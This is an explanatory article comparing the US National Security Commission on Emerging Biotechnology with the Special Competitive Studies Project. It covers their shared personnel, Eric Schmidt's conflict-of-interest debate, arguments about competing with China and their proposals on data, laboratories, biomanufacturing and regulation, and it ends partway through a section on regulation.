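# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and the Special Competitive Studies Project on US Biotechnology Policy

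## The two bodies and the people who link them

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created to study what advances in biotechnology mean for national security. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private non-profit group that makes recommendations on American competitiveness in artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Both have urged the United States to treat biotechnology as a field of competition with China. SCSP published its proposals in April 2023 in the *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (the 2023 plan). The commission's main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, followed in April 2025 with 49 recommendations.

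The two documents cover much of the same ground, and some of the same people were involved in both. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chairs SCSP and is a member of the commission. Agreement between two bodies normally lends some support to what they agree on, but how much it lends here depends on how separate the two bodies are.

Both bodies are concerned with biotechnology as the design and engineering of biological systems to make products or perform tasks. The commission estimates that biotechnology has enhanced over 90 percent of US soybeans, corn and cotton. Biomanufacturing is a narrower term for making materials, chemicals, fuels or medicines with living cells or their components. To make insulin, for example, drug makers grow microbes that carry the human gene for the hormone, then collect and purify what the microbes produce.

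### A statutory commission and a private group

Congress set up the commission through section 1091 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, the annual US defence policy law. The section, which the commission has posted on its website as *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), makes it an independent body in the legislative branch with twelve commissioners. The senior Democrats and Republicans on the House and Senate armed services committees appoint eight of them, four sitting members of Congress and four outside experts. Party leaders in the two chambers appoint the other four.

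In the act, Congress gave the commission the fairly narrow purpose of making recommendations on emerging biotechnology as it relates to the missions of the Department of Defense. But the list of matters to consider has twelve headings, including foreign investment, the workforce and ethics, and the last heading covers anything else the commission thinks relevant to national security. The commission used this latitude in its 2025 report, where it counted economic competitiveness, health, food and energy as parts of national security.

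The commission's legal standing gave it access that a private group cannot demand. Congress required the Secretary of Defense and other agencies to give it briefings and information, and told the security offices of both chambers to speed up clearances for its staff. The commissioners reviewed classified as well as public material and issued a classified annex for readers with the right clearance and a need to know.

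The commission also says it was directed to support the implementation of its advice. Section 1091, as Congress passed it, does not explicitly state this duty, but it does keep the commission in existence for eighteen months after the final report. Having lawmakers as members made that time useful. On 9 April 2025, the day after the report came out, the commission's members of Congress introduced a bill based on it, the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, according to the Wikipedia article *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The bill would set up a coordinating office for biotechnology under the President, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025).

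SCSP has no seat in Congress and no statutory right to government files, but it can choose its own subjects, timetable and tone. It presented the 2023 plan as one of a series of action plans for key technologies, and said it would look at biotechnology only from a national security perspective. It calls itself bipartisan, but no law requires it to balance its membership or find a position that both parties can accept.

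The two bodies are also funded differently. Congress allowed the Department of Defense to give the commission funds, staff, offices and administrative services without repayment. The commission may accept donated goods and services from outside government, but not gifts of money. That restriction does not apply to SCSP, which Schmidt founded as a non-profit in 2021, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Eric Schmidt*. The short description of SCSP at the front of the 2023 plan gives its mission and non-profit status but names no donors.

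### A common ancestor

Both bodies trace back to an earlier one, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission). Schmidt chaired it, and it issued its final report in 2021. The Wire China's profile *The Bridge Builder* (2022) dated his turn towards competition with China to between 2018 and 2021, around the time he chaired the AI commission. Schmidt told the magazine that the battle with China over technology platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives globally".

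SCSP grew directly out of the AI commission. Schmidt became its chairman, and Ylli Bajraktari, the AI commission's former executive director, became its president and chief executive. In December 2021, Congress passed the law creating the biotechnology commission, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commission the act's most consequential technology provision (CNAS, *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2021).

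It is harder to establish how far the AI commission served as a model for the biotechnology commission. The name plainly follows the earlier one, as does the general idea of a temporary panel that draws on industry and advises the government on a single technology. But section 1091 does not mention the AI commission, and Congress departed from the earlier design in at least one respect by reserving a third of the biotechnology commission's seats for its own members. In October 2022, CNBC described the AI commission as an outside advisory group of industry participants by design, with senior figures from Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among its members.

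### People in common

Schmidt is the strongest link because he has a formal role in both organizations. He and Bajraktari signed the letter that opens SCSP's 2023 plan, and he was one of the eleven commissioners who, by the commission's account, unanimously backed the 2025 report. SCSP's plan also mentions the new commission as one of several bodies then starting work. According to the Wikipedia article, SCSP announced in February 2025 that it would hold a joint event with the commission to mark the report's publication.

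Two other people appear in both documents. Liza Tobin was SCSP's senior director for economy and one of nine staff members whom SCSP credited in the 2023 plan. The commission thanked her in the acknowledgements of its 2025 report. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, is the only person thanked in both documents. SCSP thanked nineteen people and the commission thanked sixteen.

Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company, also links the two bodies. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jason Kelly, was the commission's first chair, as Inside Defense reported when the congressional defence committees announced the full membership in December 2022. SCSP thanked another Ginkgo founder, Reshma Shetty, in its 2023 plan. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, has chaired the commission since September 2024. Kelly was no longer a commissioner by the time of the 2025 report, so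 the commission then had eleven members instead of twelve, but it thanked him in the report.

The remaining connections go back to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In October 2021 it convened a task force on synthetic biology and the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on the life sciences. Andrea Hodgson and Mary Maxon led the task force and wrote its final report, *The U.S. Bioeconomy* (2022), with the science writer Joe Alper. They recommended a national bioeconomy strategy, at least $1.1 billion over five years for research on biological production, and $1.2 billion over two years for facilities where companies could test production at larger scales.

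Their emphasis differed from that of the two later documents. They put the move to a net-zero carbon economy first among their reasons, followed by fair regional development, leadership in a competitive global bioeconomy, and finally supply chains and national security.

The commission's 2025 report lists Hodgson and Maxon among 33 "commissioner staff designees", a category separate from the commission's own staff. The report does not match designees with commissioners, so the list does not show whether either woman worked for Schmidt on the commission. Alexander Titus, a former Defense Department biotechnology official, was a member of the task force and is now a commissioner. A Kathryn Hamilton was a research associate on the task force, and someone with the same name was later on the commission's staff, but the name alone does not confirm that they are the same person. The task force also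 had a member from Ginkgo, Patrick Boyle, according to Schmidt Futures' page *Task Force on Synthetic Biology and the Bioeconomy*.

These acknowledgements are evidence of contact, but they do not show what each person advised, whether anyone followed the advice, or who wrote which recommendation. SCSP cautioned that its plan reflected "many, though not all" of the insights it had received. The commission consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, so a single adviser's name is weak evidence of influence without some record of what that person contributed. Synthetic biology is also a small field, and almost anyone writing a national plan for it would probably consult Endy or a founder of Ginkgo.

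Shared wording and shared figures are not much better evidence. SCSP put the future value of the bioeconomy at $4 trillion to $30 trillion, the same range Hodgson, Alper and Maxon had used a year before. But those three had taken the range from other people's projections, and SCSP could have done the same.

The link through Schmidt does not depend on guesses about who listened to whom, because he put his name to the first set of proposals and then had a vote on the second. This does not show that he steered the commission, but it does mean that readers cannot treat the two documents as the findings of unconnected groups that happened to agree.

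### The dispute over Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's appointment to the commission quickly drew attention to his investments. CNBC reported on 31 January 2023 that he held stakes in several biotechnology companies through the venture capital firm First Spark Ventures, and that he would not have to give them up to serve. Becker's Hospital Review repeated the story in a short item, *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*, which includes no reply from Schmidt. The concern is that recommending more public spending on biotechnology, as the commission did, may raise the value of companies that a commissioner partly owns.

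Schmidt had faced the same complaint before, when he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while chairing the AI commission. CNBC reported that critics called this a conflict of interest, but that there was no indication he had broken any ethics rule or law. His work at SCSP has attracted similar criticism. In EE Times' *Ex Google CEO Criticized After Release of China Report*, John Pelissero, a scholar of government ethics at Santa Clara University, argued that people who advise the government should disclose any present or future private interest related to their recommendations.

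Under the act, members who do not sit in Congress count as federal employees, and all members must follow the ethics rules that the House and Senate apply to their own employees. Congress also ordered that "conflicts of interest or the appearance of conflicts of interest shall be avoided", but this wording is in the subsection on gifts, directly after a requirement to document gifts, and it is debatable whether it covers a member's existing investments. Section 1091 does not require members to sell shares. The criticism is therefore best understood as an objection to what Congress permitted, not as an accusation that Schmidt broke the rules.

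The choice has some merit. Congress wanted recognized experts from private life, and in a young commercial field many of them own or run companies. The concern applies to Kelly as well as Schmidt, since Kelly was chief executive of a synthetic biology company when he became chair.

The commission's make-up also offers some protection. Its four lawmakers are split equally between the two parties, its other members include former defence and intelligence officials, and all eleven commissioners accepted the final text. One investor would have struggled to get a self-serving proposal past the other ten. But unanimity is a weaker safeguard against a proposal that benefits the whole industry, because commissioners who own no shares may support it for other reasons. Unanimity also does not address Pelissero's point about disclosure. Readers who know what an adviser owns can decide how far to discount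 the advice, even if the rest of the panel agreed with it.

### The commission's last months

The law sets an end date for the commission but not for SCSP, though the commission's statements about that date are not quite consistent. In its 2025 report, the commission wrote that it would dissolve eighteen months after publication, as the statute required. The report came out on 8 April 2025, so the eighteen months ended on 8 October 2026.

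The commission kept working up to that date and after it. In August 2026 it visited Seattle to hear from local companies about the gap between research and domestic manufacturing (Jackson, 2026, *As U.S.-China biotech race heats up*). On 15 October, a week after the eighteen months ended, it released a paper on biotechnology and the fertilizer supply (Bergeson, 2026, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*).

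The commission had already said in a July 2024 update that its work would continue through 2026 (NSCEB, 2024). In October 2024, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat and a commissioner, introduced the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), which would have set the commission's end date as 31 December 2026. The bill would also have confirmed as valid any appointments made after the original deadline of March 2022. The last four members, including Schmidt, were not announced until December 2022.

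According to the Wikipedia article, Congress did not enact Khanna's bill, but it may have changed the date another way. The bill refers to a three-year deadline for the final report, while the original act allowed two years, which suggests that Congress had already amended section 1091 at least once. On its *About the Commissioners* page, the commission says it will dissolve in December 2026 but does not cite a law.

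## Biotechnology as a contest with China

SCSP and the commission base their proposals on much the same argument. They say that biotechnology is a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it spreads through most of the economy and changes many industries, and that AI is speeding it up. They also say that whoever leads early will gain lasting economic and military advantages, that China is pursuing that lead, and that markets alone will not secure it for the United States. Someone who accepts only the claims about general-purpose technology and AI has a reason to fund research, but no reason to restrict trade with China.

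### A technology like electricity

In the "first principles" of its 2023 plan, SCSP ranked biotechnology alongside electricity and AI. It claimed that up to 60 percent of what the world now manufactures "could one day be biomanufactured". The commission compared biotechnology to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and cited an estimate that more than a third of manufacturing industries would use biomanufacturing extensively by the end of the decade.

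The 60 percent figure comes from a 2020 study by the consultancy McKinsey. Elsewhere in the plan, SCSP gave it as a share of the physical inputs to the global economy, which is a different quantity because physical inputs include timber, crops and other things that people already grow. Either way, it is an estimate of what biology might be able to make, and it doesn't show whether companies could make those things at a competitive price.

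Biotechnology's present role is more modest. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) describes it as still "emerging as a general-purpose technology" and puts the industry at 5 percent of US GDP. Henry Miller's *Let's Make the Next Biotech Revolution an American One*, a reply in the DC Journal to an essay by Schmidt, pointed out that the revolution had been under way for more than half a century. Military use has also been slow. The commission's *Interim Report* (2023) noted that the Department of Defense had funded research for a decade on table-top bioreactors, which could make medicines close to the fighting, but they had not come into wide use.

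None of this refutes the premise, since factories also took decades to reorganize around electric motors. Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer whom both bodies thanked, suggested a reason for the delay when he testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Measures for Victory*, 2026). Scientists do not yet understand all the essential molecules of even one natural cell, which makes living systems much harder to design than circuits. But the slow record means that both bodies were still describing a prospect.

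In *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that the commission used "biotech" too broadly, without separating research from regulation or pharmaceuticals from agriculture. If China leads in one of these areas and trails in another, it makes little sense to describe biotechnology as a single race.

### AI as the accelerator

The commission's main example for the second premise was AlphaFold, an AI system that Google DeepMind released in 2021. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and most medicines work by fitting the shape of a protein. Biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. This was hard because the number of shapes a single protein could in theory take is 1 followed by 300 zeros.

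AlphaFold learned the patterns from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, mostly one at a time. According to the commission, it predicts most structures to within the width of an atom. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who used computers to design new proteins.

The commission expected AI to do the same for the rest of the field, so that innovation would take days or months instead of years or decades. It predicted "a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology", a phrase Schmidt had used a year earlier in his TIME essay *We Need to be Ready for Biotech's ChatGPT Moment*.

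AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can speed up discovery, but predicting a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine. The commission also cites a treatment for a deadly lung disease that Insilico Medicine announced in 2023, and calls it the first fully AI-generated drug. But a drug designed by AI must still go through trials in patients, which usually take years.

AI may shorten trials too. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wants companies to apply it to existing drug data to ease the requirements of early studies, as Axios reported in *China's biotech boom leaves U.S. playing catch-up* (2025). However, AI does not guarantee a US lead. The commission pointed to BioMap, a Chinese-founded company that has built a biological AI model with more than 100 billion parameters.

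### Whether an early lead lasts

The commission stated the third premise most strongly, saying that if China reaches the breakthrough first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". SCSP was more specific and expected the advantage to come from platforms, meaning shared systems for compiling data, repeating experiments and making products. It thought the countries that built them would be best placed to shape the rules.

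The commission's own historical examples count against the stronger version. Americans invented computer chips, yet the United States nearly lost the ability to make the most advanced ones. Americans were the first to fly, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and recovered in time to benefit greatly from airpower in the Second. China's rise in biotechnology is also a case of a follower closing a gap.

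Endy's testimony offers a way to defend the premise, because he distinguished between kinds of competition. A company that loses the race to develop one drug loses only that drug, and later entrants often beat the pioneer. But Endy argued that early leads in research tools compound, because scientists make many of these tools from biological molecules and use each generation to discover the next. He also expected some later contests, such as one to build an operating system for the cell, to have a single winner. On this account, a lead in tools and platforms is worth far more than a lead in medicines, a view closer to SCSP's version of the premise than to the commission's.

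The military half of the premise has less support. The commission described genetically enhanced soldiers and microbes that weaken bridges, but only as hypothetical scenarios. In its nearer-term case, it warned that US forces would run out of their preferred munitions within days in a war with China, and argued that biotechnology could help bring production of the necessary chemicals to the United States. The country would need its own factories to gain that benefit, no matter who made the discovery.

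### China's aims and the causes of its rise

China's government has been open about its ambition in biotechnology. According to the commission, Beijing announced plans for biotechnology industrial bases in 2007 and named the field a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011. Its 2026 Five-Year Plan prioritizes biomedicine, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces, according to the commission's June 2026 comparison of US and Chinese government actions.

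China could want to lead in biotechnology without intending harm. SCSP acknowledged that China was investing partly to meet demographic and healthcare problems at home. Endy recalled asking China's agriculture minister, around 2010, what he found surprising about his country. The minister answered that it had "sufficient food and water". The commission counters that China has removed the barriers between civilian and defence research, and that the authorities in Xinjiang have collected genomic data on millions of people to identify Uyghurs. Those are good reasons to worry about how China would use a lead, but they do not show how much of its programme has a military purpose.

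A harder objection is that China's success came mainly from a change to its health insurance. The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Hongyuan Xia and Tianli Xia reached this finding in a 2026 working paper on China's drug trials, which a Stanford University centre summarized in *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*. National insurance had mainly covered generic drugs. In 2016, the government began negotiating prices with companies every year and gave near-universal coverage to the new drugs it accepted. Prices fell by half on average, but sales grew so much that revenue from covered cancer drugs rose by 500 percent. Companies therefore had much more to gain from developing new drugs.

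Barwick and her colleagues attributed 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials to this reform, and 24 percent to scientific knowledge and returning talent. Industrial subsidies, international drug standards and a 2015 reform that cleared a backlog of trial applications together accounted for less than 1 percent. In *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), the commission instead credited faster trial approvals, state-directed investment funds and closer links between laboratories and factories.

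The economists' breakdown covers only cancer trials and leaves about a third of the growth unexplained. They tested subsidies by comparing cities that received them with cities that did not, which would miss the effect of any policy that helped the whole country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists several national policies that may have helped in *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), including science funding and stronger patent protection. Despite these limits, China's success is weak evidence that subsidies work.

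### What markets leave undone

SCSP argued that the market alone was "unlikely to guarantee sector leadership", because inventors might not raise enough money or find a way through regulation. In 2025 the commission said investors were retreating from newer uses of biotechnology in farming, industry and energy to medicines with more predictable returns. It added that federal research spending had fallen from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent.

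In its insurance reform, the Chinese state enlarged the market for new drugs by deciding what insurance would cover, and the bigger market did more than grants to encourage their development. The finding therefore supports the premise that private investment needs public help, but it also suggests that governments may do more as customers than as investors.

Governments can also put their own country's lead in biotechnology at risk. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *Can the United States Win the Biotech Race*, a speaker said that funding cuts, policy shocks, and global competition were straining American science.

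### Running faster or slowing China down

The two bodies shared these premises but framed the contest differently. SCSP's advice in 2023 was to "run faster". It thought democracies could outcompete China through private competition and their strength in related technologies. It also wrote that many advances "should be global public goods", and supported separation from China only in certain national security "corner cases".

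Much of what SCSP hoped for by 2030 would benefit other countries too. A global network would detect pathogens anywhere and help countries make vaccines within days. Drought-resistant crops would improve food security, biofuels would serve shared climate goals, and affordable medicines would reach everyone who needed them.

The commission called for a strategy with two tracks, "make America innovate faster, and slow China down", and said the country had three years to act. It opened the 2025 report with a fictional story in which researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that effectively ends cancer, and American patients come to rely on it. When tensions over Taiwan reach breaking point, the Chinese Communist Party cuts off the supply. Doctors ration what is left, and crowds demand that the United States abandon Taiwan.

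The threat to supply has some basis. China cut off US access to gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips, in late 2024. In an industry survey that year, 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing. But in the story China's leverage comes from controlling production. It could have the same leverage over a drug invented in Boston if the drug were made in China, and would have much less over one invented in Shanghai if an American company held a licence and made it elsewhere. The story is therefore a better argument for securing supply than for being first to invent.

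The two bodies differ in degree. SCSP also wanted to limit the growth of Chinese genomics companies, and the commission was willing to work with China "where prudent" on biosafety standards. But SCSP treated restriction as an exception, while the commission made it half of its strategy.

Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, has warned that the United States could lose ground if it puts more effort into holding China back than into moving faster itself, according to an essay from the think tank CIRSD. The commission anticipated part of this criticism, writing that protection "must go hand in hand with promotion" because small companies often have to choose between Chinese business and closure. It also wanted narrow export controls, since important biotechnologies are spread across many countries. Bourla's warning still applies where China is already ahead, because the United States has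 less technology to withhold in those areas and could learn more from China's work.

### What the counts measure

Whether China is ahead depends heavily on the measure used. The commission relied on two. The share of the most highly cited synthetic biology papers published by researchers in the United States fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 7 percent in 2023, while the share published by Chinese researchers rose from 13 to 60 percent. Companies headquartered in China started 3 percent of clinical trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023.

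Three months before the commission's report, SCSP published *Synthetic Biology* (2025), an assessment that used other measures, some of which favour the United States.

| Indicator | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited synthetic biology papers, 2023 | 7% | 60% | NSCEB |
| All synthetic biology papers, 2012–2023 | 33.6% | 21.7% | SCSP |
| Synthetic biology patents | 12.8% | 49.1% | SCSP |
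| Synthetic biology market, 2023 | $16.35 billion | $1.05 billion | SCSP |
| Registered clinical trials, 2024 | about 6,000 | over 7,100 | NSCEB |

The first two rows are compatible. SCSP's total covers twelve years, so recent changes show up in it slowly, and it counts every paper equally, however often it was cited. The commission's figure covers one year and only the most-cited papers.

Citations measure attention from other researchers, which indicates something about scientific quality but little about industrial strength. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tracks the most-cited 10% of papers over five-year periods. According to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist, the institute treats the results as a sign of a country's future technological level, not its current one.

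In the institute's 2025 data, China ranked first in 66 of 74 technologies, including synthetic biology, as You (2026) reported in *China Leads Research in 90% of Crucial Technologies*. The article also included a caution that highly cited papers do not necessarily lead to engineering skill, manufacturing capacity or commercial success. China's share also varies by field. It was 42 percent for genomic sequencing and analysis in 2023, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

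Trial starts are closer to the market, but they measure how many drugs companies are testing, not how many work. Sources disagree about when China overtook the United States. Barwick and her colleagues put it in 2020, while the commission, using a World Health Organization registry, put it in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *China is winning the first mile of drug innovation* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of trial starts at roughly 30 percent. If that estimate is comparable with the commission's, their share has grown only slightly since 2023.

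Barwick and her colleagues tested whether the high count reflected many trials of unoriginal drugs. By three measures, trials of novel drugs rose by 49 to 123 percent relative to the United States. Chinese companies accounted for 88 percent of the increase in trials after 2015, so the growth did not come mainly from foreign companies moving their research to China.

Licensing deals are stronger evidence, because the buyers are risking their own money. According to the commission, Chinese companies' share of deals with at least $50 million paid upfront rose from 5 percent in 2022 to 42 percent in the first quarter of 2025. A single quarter may be unrepresentative, but Endy reported that a third of the industry's licensing spending in all of 2025 went to medicines from China.

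China's position relative to the United States still varies by disease. In *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), the consultancy BCG found that China had a larger share than the United States of innovative drugs in clinical development for respiratory, skin and cardiovascular diseases, among others, but a much smaller share in neurology and psychiatry.

Manufacturing figures need particular care. SCSP put China's share of the world's fermentation capacity at 70 percent and the United States' share at 34 percent, which adds up to more than 100 percent. The two numbers came from different sources, one of which covered only protein fermentation.

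Broader comparisons suggest that each country leads in some areas. In June 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the United States narrowly ahead in biotechnology, NBC DFW reported. In a survey a year later, US-based leaders in industry and academia rated the two countries equal in scientific discovery. According to Endy, the respondents put China ahead in clinical trials, manufacturing and supply chains, and the United States ahead in technology transfer, talent and finance.

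### How the diagnosis changed

In April 2023 SCSP called the United States "the global leader in genetic engineering and molecular biology" and warned that the country might squander its early lead. That December the commission wrote in its interim report that the country was "still the global biotechnology leader", with China in a "sprint to close the gap". By April 2025 the commission described the country as "falling behind in key areas". In February 2026 the commission's chair and vice-chair wrote in *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* that "the United States is losing".

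New evidence explains only part of this change. The commission's figures of 60 and 28 percent are for 2023, when it still called the United States the leader. It could not have had that year's complete data when it wrote the interim report, but the trend was already visible. SCSP had noted in April 2023 that China might be the leading producer of synthetic biology research.

The commission also seems to have given more weight to research and trials than to the overall size of the American industry. Its members have not been consistent, either. In October 2025, the office of Senator Young, the commission's chair, wrote that "America still leads the world in biotechnology". A country can lead overall while falling behind in some fields, but "losing" is a stronger claim than that.

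SCSP's diagnosis changed less. It was already interested in the subject before the 2023 plan. When it launched a report on technological competition in September 2022, Schmidt told reporters that AI's "biggest issue" would be its use in biological conflict, according to The Washington Times (2022). That year SCSP also compared the United States and China in twelve areas of technology, and it repeated the comparison in its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025).

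In the new round, SCSP judged with low confidence that the United States led in synthetic biology and that the trend favoured it. *Biopharmaceuticals* (2025) rated medicines as "contested", with moderate confidence. This was a less assured view of the US position than in 2023, though still much less pessimistic than the commission's.

SCSP's proposals changed even less clearly. In *Building a biotech alliance of democracies* (2023), SCSP staff members Jafer Ahmad and Abigail Kukura called for closer work with allies and for cooperation "sometimes even among competitors". In its 2025 assessment of synthetic biology, SCSP urged the United States to gather more biological data, as the commission later did, a priority SCSP had already set in 2023. The assessment discussed export and import restrictions as an uncertainty to watch but did not recommend new ones.

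Schmidt moved closer to the commission's position. In his 2024 essay, he warned that the United States had repeatedly lost industries, from passenger cars to solar panels, by sending production abroad. He recommended secure supply chains, trained workers and more investment. In May 2025, he and fellow commissioner Dawn Meyerriecks promoted the commission's proposals for "slowing down Chinese advancement" in the TIME essay *The U.S. Can't Afford to Lose the Biotech Race with China*. They called for limits on Chinese investors' influence and for more intelligence sharing with companies.

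Schmidt and Meyerriecks's main argument was an analogy with semiconductors, where the American share of world production fell from nearly 40 percent in 1990 to just over 10 percent. The analogy fits the manufacture of medicines better than research, since the commission described biotechnology as less consolidated than the chip industry and said that small firms regularly produce breakthroughs. Schmidt and Meyerriecks also wrote that the United States was "at risk of losing" its position as global leader, which was milder than the report they were promoting.

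## Building American capacity: data, laboratories, factories and talent

Schmidt used the comparison with computer chips to warn about losing factories, and both bodies proposed ways to build them. They also wanted the government to pay for research and shared data, simplify regulation and attract more skilled workers. Their programmes are similar in scope but differ in form.

SCSP set out 22 actions under eight headings, each with an objective and a method. Several have target dates, but SCSP usually suggested what an agency "could" do and left the details for later. It priced only one programme, a network of university research centres, at $25 million to $40 million a year. It called that figure "notional" and took it from a single expert.

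The commission addressed its 49 recommendations to Congress. An appendix to its 2025 report lists a responsible agency and a five-year cost for each one, which made it easier for lawmakers to turn them into bills. By 1 August 2026, lawmakers had introduced 32 stand-alone bills containing its recommendations, according to the commission's August 2026 newsletter. The commission also publishes draft bills for some recommendations that no member of Congress has yet taken up.

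### Biological data

SCSP wanted an open library of the genomes of every species in the United States by 2027 and in the world by 2030. National laboratories would have to publish part of their sequencing work. Companies would contribute data in return for access and a share of the intellectual property, and universities would use the library freely. An engineer could then search the library for a useful gene, such as one for an enzyme that breaks down plant waste, and put that gene into a microbe that grows well in a factory.

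The library would feed into a central biobank, modelled partly on the UK Biobank. The central biobank would also hold human genomes under strong privacy protections, and SCSP hoped it would make researchers less dependent on the Chinese genomics company BGI.

The commission instead proposed a Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry where researchers could access high-quality data. The Department of Energy would create it for $700 million. The Department of the Interior would spend $355 million on sequencing organisms from public lands, a project that is smaller than SCSP's library and has no completion date. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would receive another $890 million to write standards that make biological data ready for AI.

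The standards matter because AI models learn from many examples, which have to be comparable. Suppose two laboratories measure how much of a protein a modified yeast produces, but they grow the yeast at different temperatures without recording them and report the results in different units. A model trained on both sets of results cannot separate the effect of the gene from the effect of the growing conditions. A standard would specify how to calibrate the instruments and which conditions to record. AlphaFold had an unusual advantage because it learned from protein structures in a shared public archive with a common format.

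SCSP also wanted well-organized data that researchers could combine, but unlike the commission, it did not propose a separate programme to write the standards. The commission's proposal is more practical here, because a large library of inconsistent records would have limited use for training models.

SCSP will almost certainly miss its 2027 target. In 2026 Congress was still considering America's Living Library Act, which would give the Department of the Interior 180 days to begin the first phase of sequencing on public lands, according to a commission newsletter.

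### Laboratories and research goals

Both bodies wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to expand cloud labs. In a cloud lab, a researcher programmes an experiment from a computer, and automated equipment in another building carries it out and returns the results. Other researchers can repeat the steps more exactly than they could by hand, and a small university can use equipment it could not afford to buy. SCSP suggested three or four labs, with the NSF matching academic and private money. The commission asked for a network costing $80 million over five years.

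By August 2026 the NSF had gone well beyond both requests, announcing $380 million over four years for 20 teams, plus at least $20 million from the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy. The labs also cover chemistry, metals and electronics, so not all of the money is for biotechnology. The NSF said the programme implemented the commission's recommendation, but it also said it was carrying out a priority of the White House's AI Action Plan, so the commission may have had little to do with the decision.

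For fundamental research, SCSP set the goal of building a fully synthetic cell. By 2028, universities and national laboratories would make the necessary breakthroughs in measuring what happens inside a cell, simulating it on supercomputers, and making working parts from purified molecules. By 2030, the cost of building a synthetic cell would fall to $1 million or less. The reasoning is that anyone who can build a cell from known parts must understand what the parts do. Endy described to the Senate gaps in scientists' knowledge of natural cells, which suggest that much remains to be done.

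In *Launch Grand Research Challenges to Unlock Leap-Ahead Capabilities*, a chapter of its 2025 report, the NSCEB asked Congress to fund a challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable". Biologists who add a gene to a cell often have to try many versions, whereas electrical engineers can design a circuit and expect it to work. The commission wanted at least $5 billion for the challenge over five years, with part reserved to reward teams that solve hard problems. It also wanted $1.2 billion for six new biotechnology centres within the 17 national laboratories.

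SCSP's goal of building a synthetic cell is compatible with the commission's goal of making biology predictable. The commission divided its challenge into making, modelling and measuring, as SCSP had done with the synthetic cell, so building such a cell could be one part of the larger effort. But it is much easier to tell whether someone has built a cell than whether biology has become predictable. The commission responded by breaking its challenge into smaller tasks, and the success of the challenge would depend on how well officials chose them.

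The chapter gives too little support for the $5 billion figure. The commission wrote that any smaller sum might be too little, but the only source it cited there was a 2022 magazine article about China's investment in biotechnology.

### Factories and finance

Many companies get stuck between a successful experiment and a commercial factory. A microbe that makes a chemical well in a flask may do badly in a tank holding thousands of litres, where oxygen and nutrients spread less evenly. A company needs a medium-sized plant to work out these problems, but building one is hard to justify for a product it cannot yet sell.

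SCSP proposed grants to help start-ups use contract manufacturers, and loans and other incentives for companies to build or refit their own plants. It also wanted incentives for American production of fermentation tanks and DNA sequencers. Its main target was for the United States to biomanufacture 100 essential medicines by 2028. Companies would receive funding or the use of public facilities and, in exchange, sign agreements for the government to buy their medicines in a crisis. By 2043, automated laboratories around the country would make nearly any medicine on demand.

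The commission put more emphasis on shared plants. It wanted $800 million for a national network where companies could test production before going to market, and $120 million for a centre to develop better ways of making medicines. The Pentagon would spend another $762 million working with companies on commercial plants for products it needs.

The commission also proposed a $490 million research challenge, because large-scale production would still be difficult with new plants. Scientists would work on better host organisms, raw materials and equipment, and on cheaper ways to make inputs such as amino acids, which the United States mostly imports. The commission cited the 2022 Schmidt Futures report by Hodgson, Alper and Maxon when describing how slow and expensive it is to increase production. The citation is firmer evidence of a connection than a name in the acknowledgements, though the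 point it supports is not controversial.

The commission went further than SCSP on finance. It proposed a $1.065 billion Independence Investment Fund, run by a manager from outside government, to invest in technology start-ups important to national security. It also recommended that agencies promise to buy products before companies make them. In an advance market commitment, for instance, a government agrees to buy a set amount of a product if a company can make it to the required standard. The company can then show lenders that it will have a customer.

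The economists' research on China's insurance reform supports this last idea, because a larger market did more there than subsidies. Yet the commission budgeted only $500 million, about 3 percent of its total, for creating demand: $200 million for civilian agencies, $200 million for the Pentagon and $100 million to encourage joint purchasing by NATO countries. That share understates how much the commission relied on this approach, because a promise to buy can cost little until the product exists, but research was still a much larger part of its programme.

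### Regulation, workers and allies

The two bodies proposed different changes to regulation. SCSP's main example was faster FDA approval for medicines made in the United States. The commission wanted agencies to create simple routes to market and exempt familiar products from unnecessary rules, wherever companies made them. It budgeted $100 million for this and $270 million to prepare regulators for novel products.

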